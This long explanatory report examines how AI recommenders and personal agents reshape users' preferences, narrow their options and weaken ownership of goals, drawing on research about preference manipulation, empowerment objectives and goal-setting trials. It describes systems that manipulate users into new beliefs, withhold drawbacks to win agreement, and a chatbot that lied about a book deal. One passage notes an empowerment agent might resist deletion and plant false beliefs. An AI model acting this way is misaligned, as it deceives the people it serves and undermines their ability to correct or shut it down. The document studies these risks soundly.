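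Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. He rates the first one the system shows him −100, but after that he is a believer and rates each one 100. Once the system plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. More generally, they prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will permanently change a person's preferences if it can and if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person could.

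Limiting the system to planning one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because it will then choose clickbait, which gets a high rating immediately but lowers the user's trust later. Planning further ahead would make a personal agent less likely to waste Mara's evening but more likely to raise its score by changing her.

Scoring the agent on the **initial self's** ratings seems safer, since the agent gains nothing by changing later ratings that don't count. But Mara's initial self gives the cello a 6 every year because she doesn't know that the first year would feel like a 3, or that she might later look back on it as a 9. Anyone at the start of an aspiration has much the same problem.

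An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can also keep those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind.

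Scoring the agent by a person's initial wishes doesn't even stop it from changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He hates it, rating each period of that life −10, but the agent keeps encouraging him because his initial self would have approved.

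**The final self** has the advantage of experience. After three years Mara knows what playing the cello is like. The difficulty is that there are two possible final selves, and each rates the other path low:

| Who rates both paths | Serials | Cello |
|---|---|---|
| Mara after three years of serials | 24 | 9 |
| Mara after three years of the cello | 6 | 27 |

Mara will therefore be glad of whichever path she took, preferring it to the other by 15 points after serials and by 21 after the cello. An agent scored on her later endorsement is partly rewarded for how its influence changed her. The cello wins 27 to 24, but those ratings come from two possible future Maras, who may use the scale differently. If playing made her more self-critical and she gave each year a 7, the cello's total would drop to 21 and serials would win, although her playing might be no worse.

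The agent could also raise its score by making Mara easier to satisfy. If it praised everything she did until she gave every year a 10, it would score 30, more than on either path. Carroll and colleagues say that judging a system by the final self's view gives it "carte blanche" to influence people. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

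Developers can still learn from later endorsement. If Mara spent three years on serials and then rated them 3, her regret would be fairly strong evidence against them, because her tastes had three years to adapt. Her approval would be weaker evidence in their favor, since she might have approved of either path.

### Limiting the agent's influence

Since each self gives a questionable answer, a developer could try to stop the agent from changing Mara at all. Carroll and colleagues consider several ways to do this. In one, the agent uses the ratings of the person she would have become without it. In another, it maximises her ratings at the time, as long as her preferences develop as they would have without it. Neither rule would trap her in her initial preferences, but the agent would no longer aim to help her change for the better in ways she wouldn't have managed alone.

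Both rules require the developer to know how Mara would have changed without the agent, which nobody can observe. Even ordinary changes are hard to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied ordinary people's hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney. Their preferences shifted within days, and their choices alone didn't show why. If Mara's rating of the cello dropped from 8 to 6, the agent might have influenced her, or she might just have had a bad week.

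Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that lets the agent influence Mara, but only through plans that every self she could become would rate at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. If several plans pass, the agent must not choose one when another would be rated higher by at least one self and lower by none. Reminding her about a dentist's appointment would probably pass.

The rule blocks the agent from suggesting the cello if Mara would otherwise keep watching serials. Her initial self prefers the cello by 18 to 12, and the Mara who has learned to play prefers it by 27 to 6. But the Mara who has spent three years on serials prefers serials by 24 to 9, and her objection alone blocks the suggestion. The rule defines doing nothing as safe, even though Mara's initial self rates three years of serials at only 4 out of 10.

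Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations doing nothing may be the only option that satisfies the rule. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real life, and argues that developers can't avoid deciding which changing preferences should count. Excessive caution is a particular problem for an agent that suggests projects, because almost any project worth years of effort will change the person who takes it up.

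### Asking for consent to change

The agent could instead ask Mara whether she wants to change. Before asking, it might tell her that the first year of the cello is often frustrating, that she may come to care about playing much more than she does now, and that she may lose interest in her serials. None of the four scores measures whether she wants this change.

Economists and philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't express these directly, because it rates events and not changes in preferences. They suggest that also rating these changes might capture more clearly whether influence is legitimate and respects a person's autonomy.

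Requiring consent would prevent Bob's conversion, since he would refuse, but it wouldn't protect Derek, who would happily agree to become a poet. Mara has the same problem to a lesser degree, because she would be agreeing to care about something whose value she can't yet judge. It would be more sensible for her to agree to a month of lessons than to a change in what she cares about, and then decide again with some experience.

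Alice's case shows that somebody also has to decide how long consent lasts. She agreed in advance that her assistant should refuse her later requests for junk food. If the assistant holds her to that agreement forever, she can't reset her goal, which on Chin and colleagues' account means losing some control. If it lets her withdraw whenever she likes, she can cancel the agreement on the evenings she made it for. Renewing consent every few months is a reasonable compromise, but by then the agent will have influenced the person who renews it.

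An agent can also influence the answer by how it asks. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the model got more users to go ahead by leaving out the drawbacks. If developers scored Mara's agent on how often she agreed to its suggestions, it might learn to describe the concerts and leave out the year of practicing scales.

### Accepting some influence as legitimate

People already accept that others may change what they want. Parents pay teachers to interest their children in music, and patients ask therapists to help them stop wanting things that harm them. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems that may be valuable mainly because they influence people. On this view, a cello teacher does nothing wrong if the lessons change Mara's tastes.

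However, a developer can't tell from the ratings which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example also fit other stories, including some in which the influence seems desirable. Bob might start out bored by opera and come to love it after the system plays him some. His ratings could follow the same pattern as when he became a conspiracy theorist. A developer who wants to allow the opera and forbid the conspiracy theories has to look at how the system changes Bob, including whether it tells him the truth and leaves him able to stop.

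The comparison with teachers supports some of what an agent might do. If Mara's agent describes a class honestly, helps her through a dull month and accepts her decision to stop, it influences her much as a good teacher would. But a cello teacher may see her for only an hour a week, and other people can tell her if the teacher is bad. The agent may be present all day and may decide whether she hears about other teachers. It would need stricter limits than a teacher to leave her equally free to disagree.

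Carroll and colleagues find faults in all eight rules they examine, but they are cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives whose wants are changing, and usually do so in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self should count. Carroll and colleagues think AI systems might manage this too, although commercial pressure gives them another reason for concern. A friend, though, seldom gains much from Mara choosing serials, and can't draw on millions of other people's reactions to learn how to persuade her.

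## How one system can widen or narrow a person's options over years

An agent can change Mara's life without persuading her of anything, because it selects which activities she hears about. If it ranks a string class twelfth in a list of twenty, she can still scroll down to it, and the developer can check afterwards whether she did. If it leaves the class out, she can't choose it and won't know she missed it.

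The activities she takes up change what she can do next. After a year in the string class, Mara owns a cello, reads music a little and knows six other players. She could join a summer course that requires a year's experience, and one of the players might tell her about a folk session in a pub. After a year of serials, she has none of this. The cello also limits what else she can do, since it takes up her Wednesday mornings and some of her money. But people gain skills, friends and equipment mainly for the activities they pursue, so an agent that suggests only what suits her now will find less and less to suggest in directions she never tried.

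### Suggesting in proportion to the past

A small invented model shows how much of this can come from chance. Mara has two interests, serials and the cello, and the agent's record starts with one evening of each. The agent suggests each interest in proportion to how often she has taken it up, and she always accepts. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one black and one white ball, each time putting it back with another of the same colour. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews this model and its relatives, which researchers have applied to markets, growing trees and recommendation systems.

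The first suggestion is a coin toss. If it is a serial, the record stands at two to one, and the chance that the next suggestion is a serial rises to two in three. The order of the evenings turns out not to matter. The chance of serial, serial, cello is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the chance of cello, serial, serial is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. For any particular order of n suggestions that includes k serials:

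Chance of that order = k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. There are n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) orders with k serials, and multiplying the two gives:

Chance of k serials in n suggestions = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

After 1,000 suggestions, Mara is equally likely to have watched any number of serials from 0 to 1,000. Her long-run share of serials is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. Although her two interests start out equal, one of them ends up taking more than nine-tenths of her evenings in one case in five.

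Anyone who looked at Mara's record would probably assume that the final share of serials reflected her taste. Suppose instead that she had a fixed taste for serials from the start, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and followed it independently each evening. Franchini notes that any given sequence of evenings would then be exactly as likely as it is under the urn model. So in this model nobody can tell from the record alone whether the agent discovered Mara's taste or created it. To find out, someone would have to change the suggestions and see whether her choices changed too.

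Now start the record with three serials and one cello evening. If s is the share of serials and N is the number of evenings on record, then:

Expected next share = (N × s + s) ÷ (N + 1) = s

The expected share for serials therefore stays at 75% however long the agent runs, but individual results vary a lot. The cello has a one-in-eight chance of ending up with the larger share, and serials have a 27% chance of taking more than nine-tenths.

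A developer might try to loosen this by having the agent draw one suggestion in ten at random, with both interests equally likely. The chance that the next suggestion is a serial becomes 0.9 × s + 0.05, so:

Expected next share = (N × s + 0.9 × s + 0.05) ÷ (N + 1)

Call the amount by which s exceeds one half the lead. Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

Expected next lead = lead × (1 − 0.1 ÷ (N + 1))

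The first suggestion shrinks the lead by 2%, because N is 4, but the thousandth shrinks it by only 0.01%. Multiplying all 1,000 factors gives about 0.58, so the lead falls from 25 percentage points to 14.5, and the expected share of serials falls from 75% to about 65%. The table also shows results for an agent that starts with a longer record in the same proportion, perhaps because Mara imported her viewing history. The times are based on three suggestions a day.

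| Suggestions so far | 3 to 1, none random | 3 to 1, one in ten random | 300 to 100, one in ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100 (about a month) | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| 1,000 (about a year) | 75% | 65% | 72% |
| 10,000 (about nine years) | 75% | 62% | 68% |

Franchini's general result for rules of this kind implies that the share must eventually settle at 50%. But halving the lead again after the first year would take about a million suggestions, or more than 900 years at three a day. A little randomness helps most at the beginning, while the record is still short.

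Other rules narrow a person's options more than suggesting in proportion does. An agent that always suggested the leading interest would never mention the cello again after three serials. Franchini describes a milder rule from market models, in which customers look at three earlier choices and usually follow the majority. If Mara's agent looked at three random evenings and followed their majority nine times in ten, her share of serials would settle near either 85% or 15%. An even split is stable only if the agent follows the majority less than about five times in six.

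### Refusal and boredom

Most importantly, the urn leaves out Mara's ability to refuse. If the agent records an evening only when she accepts it, refusing half the serials and half the lessons only makes the record grow more slowly. But refusal makes the narrowing worse if she accepts nine in ten serials and only six in ten lessons. The share of serials then heads for 100%, because the cello keeps getting a slightly smaller share of new evenings than it has of the record.

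Refusal restores balance if Mara turns down more of whatever she has had too much of, which is roughly what boredom leads people to do. Suppose her chance of refusing a serial equals the current share of serials in the mix, and likewise for lessons. The next evening she accepts is then equally likely to be either one, and the mix moves towards half and half. But she may tire of one sooner than the other. A service that generates new serials to her taste could keep her from getting bored for years, while the first month of scales could bore her at once.

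Simulations suggest that people's reactions to a feed affect how far it shifts their opinions. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who passively accepted a fixed recommendation drifted furthest from their original opinions. Users who cut their consumption in response returned to their original opinion but ended up getting nothing from the platform. Random, unbiased changes in users' interests did not prevent a self-reinforcing loop from forming in the simulations for *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021).

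Mara can also think of things to do herself. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) presents another model of recommendations that adapt to people's choices, in which each user knows of a set of items and sometimes chooses from it without the recommender. The urn has no such set and no third colour of ball, so it can't represent a colleague who talks Mara into joining a quiz team. In the urn model, the hundredth cello evening is also the same experience as the first, although Mara can play by then.

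The model does show that the agent has to keep track of which options it has never offered. *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2019) attributes such loops to people choosing from a limited set that the system built from their past choices. Its statistical model accounts for this by not treating options a user never saw as rejected. For Mara's agent, a year without cello evenings would be evidence of a lack of interest only if the agent had suggested some.

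### Counting options

To say whether an agent has widened or narrowed someone's options, a researcher needs a way to measure them. Mara's share of serials doesn't measure her options, because in the urn model she could play the cello throughout.

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible conditions leave no alternative to it:

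- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first condition, the cello alone ranks equal to a choir alone. By the third, they stay equal when pottery is added to both, so the cello and pottery rank equal to the choir and pottery. Swapping options in this way shows that all pairs rank equally, then all sets of three, and so on. By the second condition, larger sets rank higher, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

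Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule naive. Suppose that in March Mara knows of a serial, a string class, a choir and an allotment. By September her agent has told her of ten more serials, but the class is full, the choir has folded and someone else has the allotment. Under the counting rule, her freedom has nearly tripled, from 4 options to 11. The third condition is the doubtful one here, because adding an eleventh serial to ten others gives her much less than adding it to a choir and an allotment.

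The obvious fix for a simple count of options is to measure their variety. But someone must then decide how different two activities are, and several attempts to rank sets of options by such differences have ended in impossibility proofs. Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, defends keeping a pure count as one component of the ranking, because it doesn't favour anyone's view of which options are worthwhile. He also addresses the objection that even counting requires such a view. A cello class could count as one option or as forty, one for each piece a student might learn. A company could likewise raise its score by dividing its serials into as many separate options as it liked.

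In *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Foster compares counting options with two measures that use preferences. The first, which is standard in economics, values a set of options by the best one in it. If Mara now likes serials best, she loses nothing on this measure when the string class closes. The second allows for several preferences that she might turn out to have. A cautious version ranks one set above another only if all those preferences agree. It would count the closure as a loss, since she might come to love playing, but it often can't rank two sets.

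### What a person is able to do

A person may know about an option and still be unable to use it. The blog post *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) quotes an example about Regina, who reliably does what she says she will, and Willy, who nearly always gives in to the urge of the moment. They have identical options, so counting options would rate them equally free. But Regina is more able than Willy to use an option like a string class that needs daily practice.

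In the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, a person's options are what she can actually do and be, given her health, money, skills and surroundings. Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Likewise, an agent's viewing log would be the same for two people who watch serials every evening, even if one had turned down a string class and the other watches because no class will take her.

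The approach suits agents well because it would count an instrument, a bus route or a friend who plays as an addition to what Mara can do. It is hard to quantify because researchers have to agree on which capabilities matter and estimate what people could have done from records of only what they did. An agent trained to raise a list of approved capabilities would also favour the people who wrote the list.

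### Training agents to empower people

Computer scientists have a measure that needs no list. *Empowerment*, in their technical sense, is the amount of influence that someone's actions have on what happens later. In bits:

Empowerment = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once her choice is known

Suppose Mara is equally likely to choose any of four evenings, and each choice always leads to that evening. Knowing her choice reduces the uncertainty about her evening from 2 bits to 0, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the agent puts on a serial whatever she picks, the outcome was never uncertain and her empowerment is 0 bits. It is also 0 bits if the agent ignores her choice and picks one of the four evenings at random, but a simple count of the evenings on offer would miss this. The original definition of empowerment uses the highest value that any pattern of choices could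 give, while newer work mostly uses the value for the person's actual behavior.

Someone has to check whose influence an empowerment score measures. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to measure how well an AI agent steers events. That score does not measure the user's influence, and an agent can score high while its user does very little of the steering.

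In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants using an approximation of the user's empowerment. They reasoned that when a programmer types something predictable, her typing has little influence on the program, so the assistant should do it for her. When her next step becomes hard to predict, she is probably about to make a decision, and the assistant should stop. To build the training data without user ratings, they took programs written by another model, as a stand-in for human code, and cut each one where a language model was no longer confident about the next stretch.

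The method raised the success rate on hard problems in tests with simulated programmers by an average of 192% over an assistant trained more conventionally. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each spent 15 minutes with an assistant trained using the method and 15 minutes with an untrained model that could write only short suggestions.

| Result | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
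|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |

People also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but this could be chance because there were so few participants. The experiments covered only competitive programming problems, and nobody measured whether users had more options a year later.

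The method suits errands, where an agent trained this way might fill in a form and stop at the question that only Mara can answer. The method works less well for her evenings. The most predictable thing in her record is watching the next episode, so the same rule would start it for her. The string class is unpredictable, so she would have to think of it herself. An agent that takes over every routine step may also take over some that she would have learned from, such as tuning the instrument.

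Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that draws on Sen. Their agent doesn't try to learn what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals she might have and estimates her chance of reaching each one, with a discount for delay:

Power in bits = log₂ (sum of the squared chances)

Squaring the chance of reaching each goal favours goals that Mara can rely on. Four goals that she is certain to reach give her 2 bits, and so do sixteen goals with a 50% chance each. The chances depend on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, so Regina would score higher than Willy.

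This limits how many options the agent would offer. Suppose Mara is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as each other option on the menu. Her chance of getting what she wants is then 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + number of other options). With three options, the chance is 79%, and the squared chances summed over all the options come to 1.9. With six, the chance is 60% and the sum is 2.1. With twenty, the chance is 28% and the sum is 1.6. The agent would therefore offer about six options, whereas an agent that maximised the original form of empowerment would offer as many as possible.

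Heitzig and Potham's agent would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting on an order, particularly if it couldn't undo the result, because waiting leaves the decision with the person for longer. In their example, where a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the agent asks once and then obeys.

All of this is theory, and Heitzig and Potham say it has not yet been tested with people. They also describe side effects. In most versions of their model, the agent lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because permanently losing its help would reduce what they can do. A personal agent with this objective might resist if Mara tried to delete it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. The objective leads the agent to make people less dependent on it only if the designer has it assume that it could one day fail.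 Without that assumption, an agent that books everything for Mara would raise her score even as she forgot how to find a teacher herself.

Other people's options may shrink as well. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to raise one user's empowerment in small simulated worlds. The assistants moved boxes around a grid that a bystander also used. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, they reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. The paper gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, and an agent could do the same with the only practice room in Mara's town.

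### Opting, converting and drifting

These measures describe what a person could do at a given moment, but not how she came to be on her present path. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) addresses this with three terms adapted from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 essay on big decisions. A person *opts* when she makes a choice that will change her and that she may be unable to reverse, knowing that she is giving up another life. She *converts*, in Ji's version, when pressure moves her into new values before she can make the change her own. She *drifts* when she takes many small steps without noticing that they commit her to anything.

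The terms describe how someone came to lead a life, not whether it is a good one, since a person can drift into a happy marriage or opt for a miserable career.

The urn model describes drifting fairly well. Mara agreed to each of 1,000 suggestions, but she never decided to give up music. If her agent had asked whether she wanted to spend the next three years mostly on serials, she would at least have had a chance to choose deliberately.

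Some choices are hard even with good information. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand, and that some also change what they value. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. A person facing such an experience can't weigh the choice in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one she likes best. An agent might tell Mara that 60% of people like her are still playing after a year and that most of them are glad. She can reasonably give that some weight, as she would a friend's account, but she still won't know what it would be like to be someone who cares about playing.

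Ji argues that AI makes this kind of uncertainty look like the ordinary kind. A score or a ranked list makes it seem that the value of each future is already known and the user only has to choose. He calls the result an "illusion of opting", in which people appear to make a major choice while losing the ability to form, test and revise the goals behind it. This can happen even when people have many options and nobody is pressuring them. Ji accepts that people's aspirations have always depended on teachers, families, markets and stories. He thinks the new danger is that AI compresses these slow, scattered influences into one quick path, which looks like the person's own idea before they have understood its drawbacks or alternatives.

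His opening case is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poetry. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. His other case is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the subject look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs it leads to.

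Neither case is strong evidence for the illusion of opting. The chatbot lied to the guard, and an honest one that encouraged his poetry might have done him good. The student could have made the same mistake with a newspaper. Ji's paper is a philosophical argument without data on how often people drift because of AI, and he gives no test for distinguishing an illusion of opting from a real choice made with help.

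He also makes three somewhat more concrete demands. AI systems should state what they can't know about a future and which alternatives they make less visible. They should fit their guidance to a person's circumstances, including how well she could absorb a mistake. And when a recommended path fails, the institutions behind it should help her return to the paths she gave up. For Mara, that could mean a record of the classes her agent left out and why, and help getting a place in one later.

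### Jobs and home towns narrow lives too

One reply to Ji is that an agent also reveals options a person would never have found. Suppose Mara knew of 12 activities when she left the hospital. Over the next year her agent tells her about 30 more, and she forgets 3 that it never mentions, so she now knows of 39. A serial about a string quartet might even lead her to the cello. Her evenings could still be less varied than before if she takes up fewer of the activities she knows about. It may therefore be right both to praise the agent for widening what she knows about and to criticise it for narrowing what she does.

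The second half of the reply is that people's options were never wide. Mara's job kept her out of the Wednesday class for years. A small town may have one choir and no string teacher. As with the urn, past jobs can also shape later ones, since a person who has run one payroll gets offers to run another. An agent that searches a whole region might give people more options than they had before.

The reply is right that narrowing isn't new, so an agent should be judged against the options Mara would have had without it, not against a life with every option open. But agents narrow options differently from jobs and towns. Mara knew that the hospital's hours kept her out of the class, but she would see no sign of an omission by her agent. The agent may also drop the choir from its list because she stayed in last month, while the poster on the town's noticeboard would stay up. Her colleague mentioned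 the quiz team without consulting her viewing history, which made him a better source of surprises than the agent's one random suggestion in ten. If her neighbours' agents all make the same suggestions as hers, the neighbours will bring her fewer surprises too.

Ji thinks disadvantaged people face the greatest risk, because they have fewer trusted guides and less room for mistakes. They may also have the most to gain, since an agent can tell them about a free class or a grant that nobody around them has heard of. Even a biased agent would probably add options for someone in a village with one noticeboard, but the same agent could reduce them for someone in a city if she stopped asking her friends, who disagree about what is worth doing.

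## What happens to motivation and judgement when an agent sets the goals

After Mara hears about the string class, she still has to decide what she wants from it. She might want to be good enough to play with other people by Christmas. Her agent could write a more precise goal, such as practising 20 minutes a day, five days a week, and playing three easy pieces with the Wednesday group on 18 December. Several recent experiments bear on whether she would work as hard for the agent's goal as for her own. The answer depends a lot on *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a goal is one's own.

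### Goals written by a language model

The most direct test is *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a paragraph about SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three SMART goals, worded as if that person had written them. These participants then retyped the goals word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

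Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the quality of all 1,410 goals. People who rated 90 of the goals found a similar gap between the groups. The participants gave the other ratings and reported two weeks later what they had done.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
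| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goals (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The model wrote better goals by the usual standards, but people cared less about them. People who received the model's goals were also less confident of succeeding, even though they expected those goals to be easier. Chi and colleagues had predicted that clearer goals would make people at least as confident.

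The last row covers the 332 people who came back after two weeks, about as many from each group. People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

To find out why the groups differed, the researchers used mediation analysis. It splits the difference between two groups into a part that goes through some intermediate factor and a part that does not:

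Total difference = (difference in the factor × the factor's link with the outcome) + remaining difference

Ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the differences in participants' ratings of their goals and 32% of the effect on whether they acted. A figure above 100% means the remaining difference points the other way. The quality of the goals accounted for none of the differences in commitment, importance or confidence.

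The loss was greater among people low in self-efficacy, the general belief that one can succeed. Through reduced ownership, the model's goals lowered commitment by 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy, compared with 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above. Chi and colleagues argue that people low in self-efficacy are also the most likely to ask AI for help with their goals. Mara might well be one of them in the months after losing her job.

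Participants were randomly assigned to receive the model's goals, so the experiment is good evidence that receiving them reduced commitment. It is weaker evidence that this happened because people felt less ownership of the goals. GPT-5.2 had seen only one short reflection, and people may have felt that the goals weren't theirs because it had picked the wrong ones. The question about importance asked whether a goal reflected what the participant truly wanted, so a low answer could mean either that a suitable goal felt foreign or that the model had guessed badly. People who wrote their own goals could also have chosen things they were already doing, which would make it easy to report some action two weeks later.

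Participants could not edit the model's goals either, whereas Tempo, for example, let its users rewrite the goals it inferred. Chi and colleagues think an assistant with access to someone's history and values might narrow the gap. An agent with years of Mara's records could probably choose better goals for her than GPT-5.2 could from 100 words. But if people feel ownership of a goal because they worked it out themselves, better records would solve only part of the problem.

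### When people choose the goal and AI helps

Other experiments let people choose their own goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people in the UK picked something they wanted to do, such as running a marathon or learning Python. Each then spent 10 to 15 minutes with one of five chatbots. The simplest worked like a form, with written advice on goals and plans and a space for each. A scripted guide took people through the same task step by step. Two others added GPT-4o to that guide, one to offer tailored examples and the other to ask follow-up questions until the goal and plan were complete. The fifth combined all of these features.

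A good plan linked an action to a cue, such as practising scales right after breakfast. Independent coders scored the goals and plans from 0 to 4, and participants rated their own commitment and intention to act.

| Chatbot | Specific goal | Quality of plan | Commitment | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted guide | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guide with examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
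| Guide with follow-up questions | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All features | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Follow-up questions helped most, while tailored examples alone were no more helpful than the scripted guide. But people who used the chatbot with all the features reported a weaker intention to act than people who filled in the form. Their commitment was also lower, although that difference could be due to chance.

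Schimpf and colleagues offer two main explanations. Working out the details may have shown people how much effort a goal would take, in which case some were right to lose enthusiasm. Or the chatbot may have made the goal feel less like their own choice. They warn that too much structure could stifle interest in a new hobby. If Mara said only that she would like to play the cello, her agent might do harm by immediately asking for a target date and a measurable result, because she doesn't yet know what she wants to be able to play.

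The drop in intention comes from one question in an exploratory analysis, and nobody checked what participants did afterwards. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) did check in a later trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. They asked 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. Some only typed in their goals. Others first answered written questions about their background, their priorities and the activities that gave them energy. The rest discussed much the same subjects for about 22 minutes with Leon, a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

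Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress from 1 to 7. The average was 3.02 for those who had no help, 3.34 for those who answered the questionnaire and 3.45 for those who talked to Leon. Talking to Leon was clearly better than having no help, but its 0.11 lead over the questionnaire could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about goals in an orderly way, which people can do with a list of questions on paper. However, the app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 of them gave up during the first session. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined, so the comparison may slightly understate Leon's benefit.

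Leon's distinctive effect was to make people feel more accountable for their progress, by 0.51 points compared with the questionnaire. Each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress, so this feeling would explain 0.51 × 0.29 = 0.15 points of progress, slightly more than the whole gap. As with ownership, the researchers did not assign accountability at random, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Across all three groups, accountability fell from 3.51 at the start to 3.13 two weeks later, and Mara's might fall further if she learned that nothing happens when she ignores her agent.

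Other results from the trial also favour agents. People who talked to Leon were just as likely as the others to say that they were pursuing their goals for their own reasons. The researchers had also told Leon to put people's own priorities before the career theme, and 40% of the goals set with Leon had nothing to do with careers, compared with 11% after the questionnaire and 13% without help. So someone who talks to an agent about what to do after a payroll job might well decide to learn the cello. However, the trial has not been peer reviewed, and everyone in it had a job. Schimpf and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Terblanche and colleagues, in which people coached by a chatbot reached their goals about as well as people with human coaches.

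### How stating a goal builds commitment

According to the theory behind Chi and colleagues' study, people come to feel that something is theirs by putting effort into it, getting to know it well and controlling it. Writing a goal involves all three. Suppose Mara has to choose between playing with other people and learning the suite she once listened to. She thinks about what attracted her to each, sets one aside for now and puts the other into words. By the end she knows why she has this goal. If her agent writes the goal, she can read it in ten seconds but has to guess at the reasons for it.

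Research outside goal-setting gives the theory some support. Chi and colleagues cite the "IKEA effect", in which people value a product more because they assembled it themselves. They also cite an experiment in which people completed more of their daily tasks when reminded by a recording of their own voice rather than a generic alert.

The goal-setting experiments fit this account but do not prove it. Commitment dropped sharply when GPT-5.2 both chose and worded the goals, but changed much less when people chose the goal and a chatbot helped them refine it. However, the studies used different participants and models, and none tested choosing and wording separately. A researcher could do that by letting everyone choose a goal, then giving half of them a version that a model had reworded. If that half stayed as committed as the others, Mara could safely leave the wording to her agent as long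 as she had picked the cello herself.

People can also grow attached to goals they didn't choose. Mara's hospital made her learn its new payroll software, and she came to enjoy it. Chi and colleagues accept that this can happen but saw little sign of it in two weeks. The gap in ownership narrowed from 2.03 points to 1.61, mainly because people who had written their own goals felt less attached to them than before. Two measurements can't show whether the gap would close in about eight more weeks, as it would at that pace, or last for years.

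Participants in the experiment also got no help after the first day. A personal agent would book the first lesson, arrange the cello and remind Mara on Tuesday evening. That support might keep her going until she began to care about playing, or it might keep her doing something she would otherwise have sensibly dropped. A trial would have to last at least as long as a typical project to show which happens more often.

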